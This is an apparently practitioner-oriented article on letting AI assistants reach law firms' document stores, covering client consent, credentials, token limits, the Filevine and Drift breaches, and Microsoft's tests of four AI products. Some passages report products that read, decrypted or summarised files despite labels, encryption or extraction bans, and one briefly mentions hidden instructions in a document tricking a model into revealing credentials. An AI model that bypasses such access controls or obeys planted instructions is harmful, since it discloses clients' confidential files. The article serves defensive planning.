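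Leben, a law professor and former appeals judge, makes the fullest case that lawyers often need no specific client consent to use such a vendor, in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*. He relies on ABA Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999), which allowed lawyers to use unencrypted email because the ABA's committee thought federal law and providers' own policies sufficiently limited when administrators could read messages. Leben draws two independent arguments from this. First, if a provider's access is incidental to the service and limited by law and contract, the lawyer may not have revealed anything, in which case Rule 1.6(a) does not apply. Second, if the lawyer has revealed something, the client impliedly authorised it because the tool helps carry out the client's work.

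Leben reads Opinion 512 the same way. Its consent requirement covers tools "designed so that" their output could disclose client information, so he concludes that lawyers should look at a particular tool's design, training behaviour and terms, rather than assume that any AI tool requires consent. He also worries that if the stricter reading treats only the most expensive business products as safe, lawyers who work alone or in small firms will have to go without AI or ignore the rules. He accepts that highly sensitive information may call for consent, stronger products or no AI at all.

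The New York State Bar Association's 2024 report took the view that a lawyer who has informed consent must still protect the data and get assurances from the provider, according to Legal Dive. On that view, a firm has to secure the connection even if every client has consented.

### One connection, every client

Both sides of this dispute mostly consider a lawyer who enters selected information about one matter into a tool. Both positions are harder to apply to a firm-wide connection.

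A firm might have 1,500 current clients and files for 12,000 former ones, to whom it still owes confidentiality. If it writes to all the current clients for consent and 80% agree, it must keep the AI system out of the files of the other 300. It must also decide what to do about the 12,000 former clients, many of whom have moved, merged, dissolved or died. If the firm treats silence as refusal, it has to exclude the files of 12,300 of its 13,500 current and former clients. If it treats silence as agreement, the consent is hardly informed, because a client who never opened the letter has not considered the request.

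Even a client who replies can't be told in advance what a model will fetch, perhaps a year later and for another client's matter. A lawyer who pastes in a memo can at least tell the client which memo. An honest description of "the kinds of client information that will be disclosed" would therefore be "potentially anything in your file that our lawyers can open". Some clients would accept that, but they should see it in those words.

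Where it isn't feasible to give clients a right to consent or opt out, IARDC's guide encourages lawyers to rely on enterprise-level safeguards where possible. The lawyer in its worked example never puts confidential information into a public tool, but judges business and enterprise tools safe enough for it. Matching the type of information to the class of tool works when a person chooses what to enter, but a document store mixes ordinary leases with medical reports and witness statements, often in the same folder. Unless the firm has labelled its files reliably, the most sensitive document in the store should determine the safeguards for all of it.

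Leben's position is stronger on some points. Many firms already keep their whole store on a vendor's servers, as every NetDocuments customer does, and don't ask for consent matter by matter. If bounded access by a storage company is acceptable, a firm can fairly ask why bounded access by an AI company is not. The number of clients covered can't be the whole objection, because the storage company also holds every client's documents.

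An AI system moves text out of files and into answers, whereas a storage company keeps each file where the firm put it. This difference weakens the argument from implied authorisation in particular. If the system answers the retail chain's lawyer by fetching a lease that the firm negotiated for a rival chain, the rival's text goes to the AI vendor. That disclosure doesn't help carry out the rival's representation, which may have ended years ago, so it is hard to see how the rival impliedly authorised it. Comments to Rule 1.6 let lawyers in the same firm share client information with one another unless the client has instructed otherwise, but that doesn't extend to an outside vendor. The firm would have to rely on Leben's other argument, that bounded access reveals nothing.

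Opinion 512 focuses on self-learning tools, but its concern that a tool's output might disclose one client's information to someone else also applies to connectors. A model that never trains on the firm's data can still make that disclosure if a connector places one client's document in an answer written for another. So if Leben is right that the test is a tool's actual design, an assistant that would pass on its own may fail once it has a firm-wide connector.

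Leben's own examples support the same conclusion. In one, a careful lawyer has thousands of pages of medical records to summarise. She opens a separate workspace, uploads only the records she needs, has the AI system replace names with pseudonyms, moves only the summaries into her main workspace and deletes the rest. Nearly all these precautions depend on her choosing the files, and standing access removes that choice. His argument from cost is also weaker for large firms that can afford to negotiate their contracts.

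Neither view offers much support for an assistant that can search every client's files from any conversation. Both are easier to satisfy if the assistant can search only the matters a lawyer is working on. The firm can then describe the use in the engagement letter for that matter, and implied authorisation fits because the text goes to the vendor to do that client's work. Many firms also want to search across clients to find precedents. It is safer to run those searches on a separate collection of documents from clients who have agreed.

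Accountants in the United States work under a stricter version of the same rule. Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a taxpayer's return information unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to another preparer in the United States who helps with the return without making substantive decisions about the tax. Otherwise, the preparer generally needs written consent that names the recipient, the purpose and the information. Consent that states no period lapses after a year. An accounting firm that connects its store to an AI system must therefore check whether each vendor fits an exception, and whether staff will use the system for anything other than preparing returns. A general statement in the engagement letter that the firm uses AI would not meet the consent rule. Law firms have no equivalent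 statute, but they should also consider naming the recipient and setting an end date when they ask for client consent.

### What to record before connecting

A firm should write down its answers to these questions, because compliance with Rule 1.6(c) depends on its efforts, and a regulator or client may ask about those efforts years later. The record needs to cover consent, client restrictions and the vendor's terms.

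**Consent wording.** The firm should decide which clients get notice, which it will ask for consent, and what it will tell them. "We may use artificial intelligence in providing our services" tells a client almost nothing. A more useful clause might read:

> We use [assistant], supplied by [vendor], to search and read our files on your matters. When one of our lawyers asks it a question, passages from your files go to [vendor] and [model developer]. They may keep that text for up to [30] days but must not use it to train their models. The assistant chooses the passages, so we cannot tell you in advance which documents it will read. You may ask us at any time to exclude your files.

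That wording is true only if the firm has confined the assistant to the client's own matters. If lawyers on other matters can reach the same files, the firm has to disclose that in the clause. The last sentence also commits the firm to being able to exclude a client, so the firm should test that it can do so before making the promise.

Many corporate clients send their lawyers outside-counsel guidelines, which set conditions on how the firm handles their work. Leben notes that these may require particular tools or forbid certain uses of AI, and that they bind the firm even where Rule 1.6 would allow more. California lawyers have a professional duty to follow a client's instructions on AI. Court protective orders can also limit AI use.

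When lawyers enter documents manually, only the team on a matter needs to know its client's terms. With standing access, a lawyer who has never worked for the client can break those terms by asking a question that happens to retrieve its files. The firm therefore needs one register of client restrictions, covering open and closed matters, and someone has to check the connection's settings against it before launch and whenever new terms arrive. The register should record exactly what each client prohibits, since a ban on training is much easier to meet than a ban on all generative AI. Excluding a client's workspace may not be enough, because its documents often appear in precedent collections and other clients' matters.

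**Vendor terms.** Under Alabama State Bar Formal Opinion 2026-01, a lawyer who deploys an AI tool without basic due diligence hasn't met the duty of competence. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), lawyers should find out whether the vendor keeps prompts, whether it may train on them, who can see them, what it commits to by contract and how it secures the data. The answers also need to cover the model's developer, if that is a different company, and the text a connector fetches as well as what the lawyer types.

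| Term | What the contract should settle | What standing access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | How long each company keeps prompts, fetched text, answers and logs | Client text builds up in conversation histories, where the firm's own deletion schedule doesn't reach |
| Training | Whether anyone may use the text to train or improve a model, including text attached to user feedback | One wrong default affects every file the connection can reach |
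| Staff access | Which employees and subcontractors may read the text, for what purposes, and whether the firm hears about it | Vendor staff may see documents that the firm's own lawyers never opened |
| Deletion | What triggers deletion, how soon it happens, and whether it covers indexes, caches and backups | A client who withdraws consent may have text in hundreds of conversations about other matters |

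Under California's SB 574, a firm may have to show that the lawyer authorised everyone who can see the inputs. That would be difficult if the contract lets unnamed contractors review conversations for safety or support.

Deletion terms are often the hardest to negotiate, since vendors' standard terms may cover the end of the contract but not the departure of a single client. A firm should ask the vendor to show how it would remove one client's text without interrupting the service for other clients. If the vendor can't do this, the firm should either shorten the retention period until the limitation hardly matters or leave the promise of deletion out of its consent letters.

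## Choosing the connection and the credential

A firm that has worked out its duties to clients still has to choose whose access rights the AI system will use, and whether the connector will copy documents into an index or fetch them from the store each time. The vendor may have made both choices when it designed the product, so the firm should find out before it buys.

### Whose rights the AI system uses

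The choice between delegated access and a service account largely determines how much the AI system can reach. Suppose a firm's store holds 20 million documents and a lawyer's own account opens 400,000 of them. With delegated access, the assistant can use only those 400,000 to answer the lawyer's questions. With a service account that opens the whole store, it can also use the other 19.6 million, unless it applies the lawyer's permissions itself.

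| | Delegated access | Service account |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whatever the user can open, including files open to them by mistake | Whatever an administrator allowed, from one folder to the whole store |
| Accountability | The store's log names the user but may not show that software made the request | The log names the software but may not show who asked |
| Background work | Awkward, because the user's sign-in expires and the user may leave | Straightforward |
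| Revocation | Ends for one person at a time, usually with that person's account | Stops the tool for everyone at once, but a forgotten account outlasts the staff who set it up |

A service account can be narrower than delegated access. An agent that checks for new filings in one lawsuit needs only that matter's workspace, perhaps 3,000 documents, and an administrator can create a service account that opens nothing else. If the same agent used the lead partner's access rights, it could read every matter the partner has joined. Delegated access suits a lawyer's own questions, while a tightly limited service account suits a single repeated job.

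Each option leaves a gap in the record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, explains that systems often log an agent's request the same way as the user's own. If a trainee's account opened 300 files last night, such a log doesn't show whether the trainee or an assistant opened them. With a service account, the log shows that the assistant opened the files, but the firm needs the AI application's records to learn who asked.

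The main argument for giving an agent its own rights is that it may work in the background for days, while a person's sign-in normally lasts for one working session. South's example is an agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee over several weeks. The firm could keep renewing one person's sign-in for those weeks, but then all of that person's rights would stay active day and night for one task. South prefers to give the agent a lasting identity, separate from the user who started it, but warns that such an identity is also a valuable target for thieves.

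An agent with narrow rights will sometimes need access beyond them. Under an OpenID Foundation standard, the agent asks for approval through a separate channel, such as a notification on a partner's phone, and can continue other work while it waits. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that a user's click inside the assistant, by contrast, doesn't count as authorization until the sign-in service has issued a matching grant. On that view, an "Ask First" setting may prevent mistakes but doesn't change what the credential can open.

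Under either option, revocation is harder than it appears. If 900 lawyers each connect three AI tools, the firm has 2,700 connections to track. Disabling a lawyer's account should end that lawyer's three connections, although a token already issued may keep working until it expires. South also distinguishes revoking a credential from removing the agent's identity. If the firm revokes only the credential, the agent's registration and its place on access lists remain, and somebody can later reactivate them.

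When an agent serves a whole team, several people may have authorized it. *VERA*, a system described in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), keeps a shared agent running as long as at least one independent authorization remains valid. This is convenient when one of two partners on a deal leaves the firm, but it also means that a partner who withdraws consent can't assume the agent has stopped.

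### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known for decades that a program with broad rights can end up using those rights for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name and tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The company let the compiler write to its own directory to save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

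Hardy traces the failure to the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to state which it was using. An assistant with a firm-wide service account is in the same position. If a trainee asks about staffing and the assistant requests a redundancy plan, the store checks that the service account may open the plan, which it may, but does not check whether the trainee may.

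The assistant's developer can make it check the trainee's rights before releasing any text. The firm then depends on the AI vendor to apply the store's access rules correctly for every document. Hardy's team first tried a similar fix, letting the compiler declare which authority it was using for each request. They soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities and that the fix didn't cover permissions other than file access. Hardy came to prefer "capabilities", each of which identifies one resource and carries the permission to use it, so a program can't name a file without also showing a right to it.

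Delegated access achieves part of this. The assistant sends the trainee's authority with each request, so the store blocks access to the redundancy plan. But the token covers everything the trainee can open, whereas a true capability would cover only the document needed for the task.

A connector can also combine delegated access with a service account. In October 2025, South noted that MCP didn't yet fully standardise how a server signs in to the system behind it, and that developers often wrote their own arrangements. A lawyer might therefore sign in to a connector by name while the connector reads the store through a service account with full access, and the sign-in page may not show this. Kasselman and colleagues warn that passing the lawyer's token straight through to the store makes theft easier. They recommend that the connector exchange it for a new token meant for the store. A firm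 should ask each vendor which account the store checks when the assistant requests a document. For a lawyer's own questions, it should be the lawyer's account.

Delegated access can also disclose confidential information when other people read the answer. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. Because the agent has the officer's access rights, it may disclose salaries that most of the channel isn't allowed to see. In a law firm, a partner might add an assistant to a deal team's channel that includes a secondee from the client. The assistant should use only documents that everyone in the channel can open, but South says there is no standard method for identifying them. Until a vendor can demonstrate one, it is safer to keep delegated assistants out of shared channels.

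### Limits on the token

An access token carries a permission scope, but scopes are often coarser than their names suggest. MCP's sign-in uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access without sharing a password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define what the user may do. A scope named "read documents" therefore prevents the application from editing or deleting documents but still lets it read all 400,000 of the lawyer's documents.

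Read-only access is still worth insisting on because it prevents an agent from overwriting a signed contract, moving a file into an open folder or changing an access list. It doesn't prevent disclosure, however, because disclosure happens when text leaves the store. The restriction applies only to the connection to the store, so an agent that can also send email can still send a client's memo to the wrong person.

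A short token lifetime limits how much a thief can take. Suppose a stolen token lets software fetch two documents a second. In one hour it could copy 7,200 documents, or 1.8% of the lawyer's 400,000. Copying all of them would take about 56 hours. A one-hour token therefore protects most of the documents, unless the thief also has the refresh token and can keep obtaining new ones. A firm should ask how long both tokens last.

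South considers time limits poorly suited to software that works fast, and suggests also limiting the number of uses. A token good for 50 fetches would cap the loss at 50 documents, however fast the software works. An ordinary question rarely needs more than that, but a large document review would need a higher cap and perhaps its own credential.

Kasselman and colleagues want agents' credentials to be short-lived, carry an explicit expiry time and be cryptographically bound to the agent. Binding matters because anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, whereas a thief who copies a bound credential also needs a secret key that the agent keeps. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys (long-lived passwords for software) an antipattern for agents, because the keys can't be used to verify who is using them and are hard to replace.

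They also insist that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The application around the model should hold the token and add it to each request. Then a document with hidden instructions can't trick the model into revealing the token, because the model doesn't have it. *AI Identity* (2026), another survey, describes a stricter version, in which a vault keeps the credentials and gives other software only a reference to them.

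### What a leaked credential exposed

Two incidents in 2025 show how much the reach of a credential matters once someone else obtains it.

Filevine sells case management and AI software to law firms. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), a security researcher's own account, reports that on 27 October 2025 a service on one of Filevine's websites returned a Box access token to a visitor who hadn't signed in. The token had administrator rights over one law firm's entire Box store. To confirm this, the researcher searched for the word "confidential" and got nearly 100,000 results. The researcher then stopped and told Filevine, which confirmed on 21 November that it had fixed the flaw.

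The researcher praises Filevine's response and says the incident involved one law firm and a non-production instance, with no effect on other clients. However, the token from that instance opened the firm's current files. The number of sensitive files could be well below or well above the 100,000 search results, because many ordinary contracts contain the word "confidential" and many sensitive documents don't. The account contains no evidence that anyone else found the token, but it doesn't rule that out.

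Two separate mistakes combined here. The service issued a token without checking who was asking, and the token gave access to everything. If the token had covered a single matter folder, there would still have been a breach, but only of one client's files. Judging by the researcher's description, the service recommended folders for a project, which should not require administrator rights.

The other incident involved Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected Drift to their own systems, chiefly Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer records. From as early as 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous customers, according to an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce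 Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The attacker took refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*).

Salesforce customers had already given Drift access, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues widened their warning and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. An AI vendor that holds tokens for hundreds of law firms would be a similarly attractive target, and a firm could lose client files through a break-in at a vendor its clients have never heard of. The attacker also searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems, which turn up in law firms' correspondence too.

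The Drift case supports using narrow, individual credentials. The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but could reach only those that had been specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. By contrast, Filevine's single administrator token gave access to a whole firm's store.

### Separate identities for agents

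Delegated access would be much easier to audit if each token named both the lawyer and the agent. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the agent sends its own credential and the lawyer's token to the sign-in service, which issues a new token with the two identities in separate fields. The store can then apply the lawyer's rights while recording that an agent made the request. It could also apply stricter rules to agents, such as barring them from opening documents in a merger workspace.

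*AI Identity* argues that without this step, developers who apply OAuth to agents tend to replay the user's token or fall back on broad static keys. Either practice destroys the accountability OAuth was meant to provide.

Standards bodies agree on the goal but haven't finished the details. South identifies the lawyer in the token's subject field and the agent in an "actor" or similar field. Kasselman and colleagues also use the subject field for the lawyer but identify the agent in the application ID field. Under either scheme, a log that records only the subject field will show only the lawyer. Before relying on a vendor's claim that its agents have their own identities, a firm should check a log entry.

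Chains of agents are further from a solution. An assistant might pass a research task to another agent, which calls a third to fetch documents. The store would then need a record of the whole chain back to the lawyer, with rights that narrow at each step. According to *AI Identity*, the lack of a standard format for these chains is a blocking gap for companies that want to adopt agents.

Kasselman and colleagues' paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, all of which have products in this market. An IETF working group adopted the draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own. The new draft is still not a standard, so a vendor that claims to comply with it is relying on a text that may change.

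In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and limit its rights. They asked for comments by 2 April. One question they asked but left open applies directly to document stores. When an agent combines data from several sources, how should a company decide how sensitive the result is and whether the user may see it?

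*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a 10 November talk, counts more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. Even when finished, NIST's guidance may not cover every assistant. Booth and colleagues exclude systems that only retrieve passages and generate an answer from them, and many lawyers will use AI with a document store in this way. Firms connecting an assistant now will have to write their requirements into contracts instead of citing a finished standard.

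### Copying the store or asking it

A synced connector uses a separate index, which lets the AI vendor search quickly and in ways that the store's own search may not support. With a live connector, the store checks permissions at each request. According to Cameron, the MCP connections from iManage and NetDocuments are live.

The choice also affects the credential. A synced connector that indexes a whole store for all its users normally needs an account that can read everything in it, in addition to any sign-in by individual lawyers. The index must also hold a copy of the access rules and apply them to each question. It therefore becomes a deputy of the kind Hardy described, because it holds everyone's documents and determines who may see which.

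The copied rules go out of date. Suppose the index syncs every 24 hours and an administrator withdraws a lawyer's permission at a random moment. The old permission stays usable for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. If each sync takes three hours to process before it takes effect, the average rises to 15 hours and the maximum to 27. In general, for a sync interval *T* and processing time *p*, the average delay is *T*/2 + *p* and the maximum is *T* + *p*.

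Permission changes and lawyers' questions aren't spread evenly over the day, though. If the index syncs at 2 a.m. and an administrator removes an associate from a matter at 9 a.m., the associate's assistant can still search that matter for the rest of the working day. If the change is made at 6 p.m., the permission stays in place for eight hours, but the associate may be asleep for most of that time. Syncing every hour would cut the average delay to 30 minutes, plus processing time.

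The 24-hour figure also assumes that every sync updates the access rules. Microsoft calls the delay a "stale permissions window" and says its length depends on whether the sync is full or partial. If the daily sync picks up only files whose contents have changed and a full sync runs on Sundays, an old permission could last up to a week, because taking someone off an access list doesn't change the file's contents. Firms should ask vendors how quickly the index reflects a change in access rights, which may take longer than a change in a document's text. This delay also determines how soon a new information barrier takes effect.

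A synced index can avoid most of this delay by checking permissions with the store before it releases any text. If the index finds ten likely passages, the store confirms whether the user may still read each source document, and only the permitted passages reach the model. Microsoft recommends running this kind of check with each question. The check makes answers somewhat slower, and the index still holds a second copy of the files.

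A live connector has weaknesses too. Text still leaves the store when the model retrieves it, and withdrawing a permission doesn't remove text from earlier conversations. Microsoft adds that the requests and responses can disclose file names, folder paths and snippets even if nobody fetches a full document. A folder name such as "Project Heron – hostile bid" may be enough to reveal a confidential bid.

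A synced index is best suited to a collection that everyone at the firm may read, such as model contracts and precedents from clients who have agreed to that use. Permissions in such a collection seldom differ between lawyers, so out-of-date rules matter less and better search is more valuable. For live matters, where people join and leave teams every week, the delay in updating permissions is hard to justify.

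### Microsoft's tests of four products

Microsoft has published results, dated 18 May 2026, from tests in which it asked four AI products to summarise files in SharePoint, its document store. The products were Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, the last three using connectors to Microsoft 365. Microsoft gave each product the same prompt, with the file's name and a link, and changed the restrictions on the file. Microsoft sells Copilot, chose the test conditions and published the results to persuade customers to keep their data within Microsoft 365.

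Several conditions involved sensitivity labels, which mark a file as confidential and can encrypt it or restrict its use. These are the results that bear most on confidentiality:

| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access, as of the last sync | No access, as of the last sync | No access |
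| Sensitive and labelled, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read the file | Read the file | Read the file |
| Encrypted, user has access | Read the file | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt |
| Encrypted, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Decrypted a "content preview" |
| Encrypted, open in Excel, extraction of content forbidden | Blocked | Summarised the content | Not applicable | Summarised the content |
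| Site restricted to certain groups, user outside them | No access | No access | No access | Said the file existed and summarised it from search metadata |

In the most basic test, all four products refused a file that the user couldn't open. Microsoft qualifies this result for ChatGPT and Gemini where they use synced connectors, because their answers then reflect permissions as of the last sync. The published tests didn't measure how long a withdrawn permission stayed usable in any of the products.

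Copilot did best because it complied with every block and was the only product that could read an encrypted file for a user entitled to it. Part of that advantage comes from the test design, since the policy in the second row was "configured to block Copilot processing" and predictably did not stop the other three products. The result still matters to a firm that relies on such a policy and assumes it covers every AI tool. When a file contained sensitive information but had no label, all four products read it.

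For a firm whose main concern is disclosure, the rivals' failure to decrypt files is the safer result, although it looks bad in Microsoft's comparison because it makes the tools less useful to people with proper access. ChatGPT's clearest failure was in Excel, where its add-in summarised a workbook despite a restriction on extracting its content. Claude's add-in did the same, and Gemini had no add-in to test.

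Claude did worst in two other rows. The last one is the most serious for a law firm, because a site open only to certain groups is close to how many firms separate matters. A lawyer outside the group learned that the file existed and received an outline of its subject. Claude's result on encrypted files is harder to interpret. It didn't decrypt a file the user was entitled to read, but it decrypted a preview once a policy aimed at Copilot was in place. That policy shouldn't have made Claude able to read more. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference or report how many times it ran each prompt, so the preview may reflect some other difference between the files or the runs.

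Each test prompt named a file and linked to it, so the tests mainly show whether a product will open a restricted document on request. Much of the danger from standing access comes from ordinary questions that bring up documents nobody asked for, and Microsoft's published results mostly don't cover that. A partial exception is the test of a SharePoint setting that hides a site's files from search. With the setting on, none of the products could find a file unless the user had recently worked with it, although Copilot could still read a file that was open in an Office application.

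Microsoft concludes that data is safest when it stays within Microsoft 365. For a firm that keeps its files in SharePoint, Copilot does avoid sending them to another AI vendor. But if the files are in iManage or NetDocuments, Copilot is an outside tool, and the firm should ask Microsoft the same questions about credentials, copying and old permissions.

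## Narrowing what the AI system can reach

Even a well-chosen credential usually gives an AI system access to more documents than a task requires. If a lawyer's account opens 400,000 documents, an assistant with delegated access can search them all, even to answer a question about one lease that may require only a few hundred. The firm has to decide what the AI system may reach for each piece of work and enforce that decision outside the model.

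### The reachable set

The AI system should have access only to documents that the user may read, that are needed for the matter, and that are permitted for the task.

Suppose the lawyer's account can open 400,000 documents and the matter's workspace holds 6,000. The task is to check notice periods, which requires leases, deeds and formal notices. The workspace holds 900 documents of those types. If the lawyer can open all 900, the AI system can reach only those 900, or about one in 444 of the documents the account can open.

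Checking only one or two of the conditions changes which documents the system can reach. If partners have locked 40 of the 900 documents to themselves, the system can reach 860 when all the conditions are checked. A service account confined to the workspace would still reach the 40 locked documents unless another control checks the lawyer's rights.

The smaller set makes a wrongful disclosure much less likely. When the system could reach the whole account, with 2% of it wrongly shared, the chance was about 18% per answer. Inside the lawyer's own matter, the main danger is a document that someone misfiled there. If one document in 500 is misfiled, the matter's 900 documents include about two, and the chance falls to 2%. The limit also means that a thief with a one-hour token could copy only 900 documents instead of 7,200.

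Narrowing access can cause the assistant to miss answers. Suppose a complete answer depends on 20 documents, of which 17 are among the 900, two are emails in the same workspace and one is in an older matter for the same client. The assistant can then find at most 85% of what it needs, and one of the missing emails may have extended the notice period. A task filter should therefore allow a broad range of document types. Adding the matter's emails might raise the set from 900 to 4,000 documents, which is still 1% of what the account can open.

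### Finding files open to everyone

The matter and task limits depend on documents being filed correctly, and some searches will need to go beyond those limits, so the firm also has to clean up *U*. It should start with whatever everyone at the firm can open.

Microsoft has published the most detailed procedure, which covers SharePoint. *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* describes a report that records who can access what across all SharePoint and OneDrive sites at one moment. Microsoft also offers a report of site permissions for a given user. Running this second report on the account of a new trainee who has not yet joined any matter is useful because almost everything that account can open is open to everyone.

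Microsoft recommends quarterly snapshot reports, plus monthly reports on new sharing links and on sharing with "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that covers the whole staff. If someone opened a folder to the whole firm at a random time, it would go unnoticed for about 45 days on average with quarterly snapshots alone, and about 15 days with the monthly reports added.

A firm on iManage or NetDocuments can follow the same order by listing its largest groups and the workspaces each can open. It should also check individual folders and documents, because a workspace with the right members may contain a folder that a partner once opened to everyone.

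### Repairing or excluding them

The firm can fix an overshared folder by removing the people who shouldn't have access, or it can leave the permissions alone and exclude the folder from the AI system.

Repairing permissions is the better remedy because it also stops people from opening the file by hand, but it is slow. In SharePoint, an administrator can ask each site's owner to review who has access and remove the excess. These reviews covered only the top 100 sites in a report, at least as of March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for data access governance reports*. EPC Group, a consultancy that sells this work, estimates 4–6 weeks for a limited group of users, 8–16 weeks for a whole organisation, and six months where staff have shared many individual items with everyone. Microsoft's *Episode 1*, a guide to preparing for Copilot, allows 2–4 weeks for finding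 and restricting overshared sites. Microsoft wants customers to start using Copilot soon, and EPC Group benefits if the job looks large, so a firm should time the work on a few of its own sites before planning the rest.

Repairing permissions also takes access away from people who were using it. Microsoft rates the effect on users as medium for this reason. A litigator who has long borrowed clauses from an open property folder will lose that source, and the litigator's AI assistant will give less complete answers without it.

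Excluding a site is quicker. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides a SharePoint site from organisation-wide search and from Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting leaves permissions unchanged, so anyone with access can still open the files directly. Microsoft presents it as a way to give organisations time to repair permissions, and warns that overuse makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete.

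In connector tests Microsoft published in May, this setting still let through files the user had recently worked with. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a fix on 14 July and was deploying it by early August.

Two-thirds of organisations surveyed by CoreView, a vendor in the Microsoft 365 security market, had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. Petri advises against indefinite delay and suggests hiding the obvious high-risk areas first, then looking for less obvious oversharing. That order makes sense for a law firm too, since it can exclude its human resources and merger workspaces in days but may need months to find forgotten folders.

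### Leaving restricted collections out

The AI system should not have access to some collections, even when their permissions are correct. These include partners' pay, staff disciplinary files, documents under a court's protective order, and the files of clients who have refused AI. Lawyers on a restricted matter may read its documents, but the AI vendor is not allowed to receive the text.

A firm can restrict the AI system with a deny-list, which names the collections it must not reach, or an allow-list, which names the only ones it may. A deny-list causes little trouble until someone opens a new merger workspace and forgets to add it, at which point the AI system can search it immediately. With an allow-list, the same mistake leaves the AI system unable to search the workspace, and the merger team complains. An allow-list leads to more missed answers and more requests to administrators,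 but people tend to report its mistakes.

An allow-list may also be less strict than it sounds. In SharePoint, administrators can limit Copilot to a list of up to 100 sites. A Microsoft notice announcing the feature lists what Copilot can still reach in addition:

- sites the user visits often
- the user's own OneDrive files, chats, emails and calendar
- files that others shared directly with the user
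- files the user has viewed, edited or created

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* adds that the control doesn't affect searches within a single site. A busy partner's emails and recent files are probably among the firm's most sensitive material, and the AI system can still reach all of them with the 100-site list in place.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, doubts that this kind of work can succeed. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole, and recommends that organisations assume agents will find it, then detect and react quickly. Zenity benefits if companies spend on monitoring, but his comparison fits a deny-list well, because someone has to find and block every sensitive file. It fits an allow-list by matter much less well, because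 a redundancy plan in a forgotten folder stays out of reach even if nobody finds it.

### Access by matter, with an end date

Most law firms already record who is working on which matter, if only for billing. A firm can use that record to decide which workspaces the AI system may search for each lawyer. The lawyer picks the matter before typing a question, or opens the assistant from inside the matter's workspace, and the software adds the matter number to every search. The model shouldn't choose the number, because a wrong guess would move the search into another client's files.

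Confirming who is on each matter's team takes little staff time if the records are sound. A firm that opens 2,000 matters a year and spends five minutes confirming each team would spend about 167 hours. Missed answers are a bigger drawback, because a client's older matters often explain the current one. The firm can let lawyers add the same client's other matters to a search one at a time, and run precedent searches in a separate collection. Keeping conflicted teams apart takes further controls, since a lawyer may join the wrong team.

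Granting access by matter keeps it narrow only if the access also ends. Suppose a lawyer joins 12 matters a year, each with 6,000 documents, and never loses access to any. After five years, the lawyer's account can reach 60 matters and 360,000 documents. If only eight of those matters are live, expiry dates would cut the total to 48,000 documents.

A sensible rule is to end access when the matter closes or after 90 days, whichever comes first, unless a partner renews it. For 900 lawyers with eight live matters each, that means 7,200 grants and about 28,800 renewals a year, which would take 160 hours at 20 seconds each. The greater danger is that partners will renew everything without looking, so the closing date in the billing system is a more dependable trigger for ending access.

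Expiry can also cause errors that lawyers don't notice. If access lapses during trial preparation, the AI system will answer from whatever it can still reach, and the answer may look complete. The system should therefore show the lawyer which matters it can no longer reach. The firm can limit the disruption by ending only the AI system's access, so that the lawyer can still open the old files.

### Separating reading from other actions

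An agent that is allowed to read a matter doesn't necessarily need to write to it, send documents out of it or change who can open it. Each action should require its own permission, and the firm shouldn't grant these permissions in order of convenience.

*Writing* is the easiest to allow safely. The firm can let an agent save new drafts to one folder but not overwrite or move anything. Only people who can open all the documents the agent drew on should have access to that folder, or a draft will reveal their contents to people who couldn't open the originals. Someone then has to file the good drafts and delete the rest.

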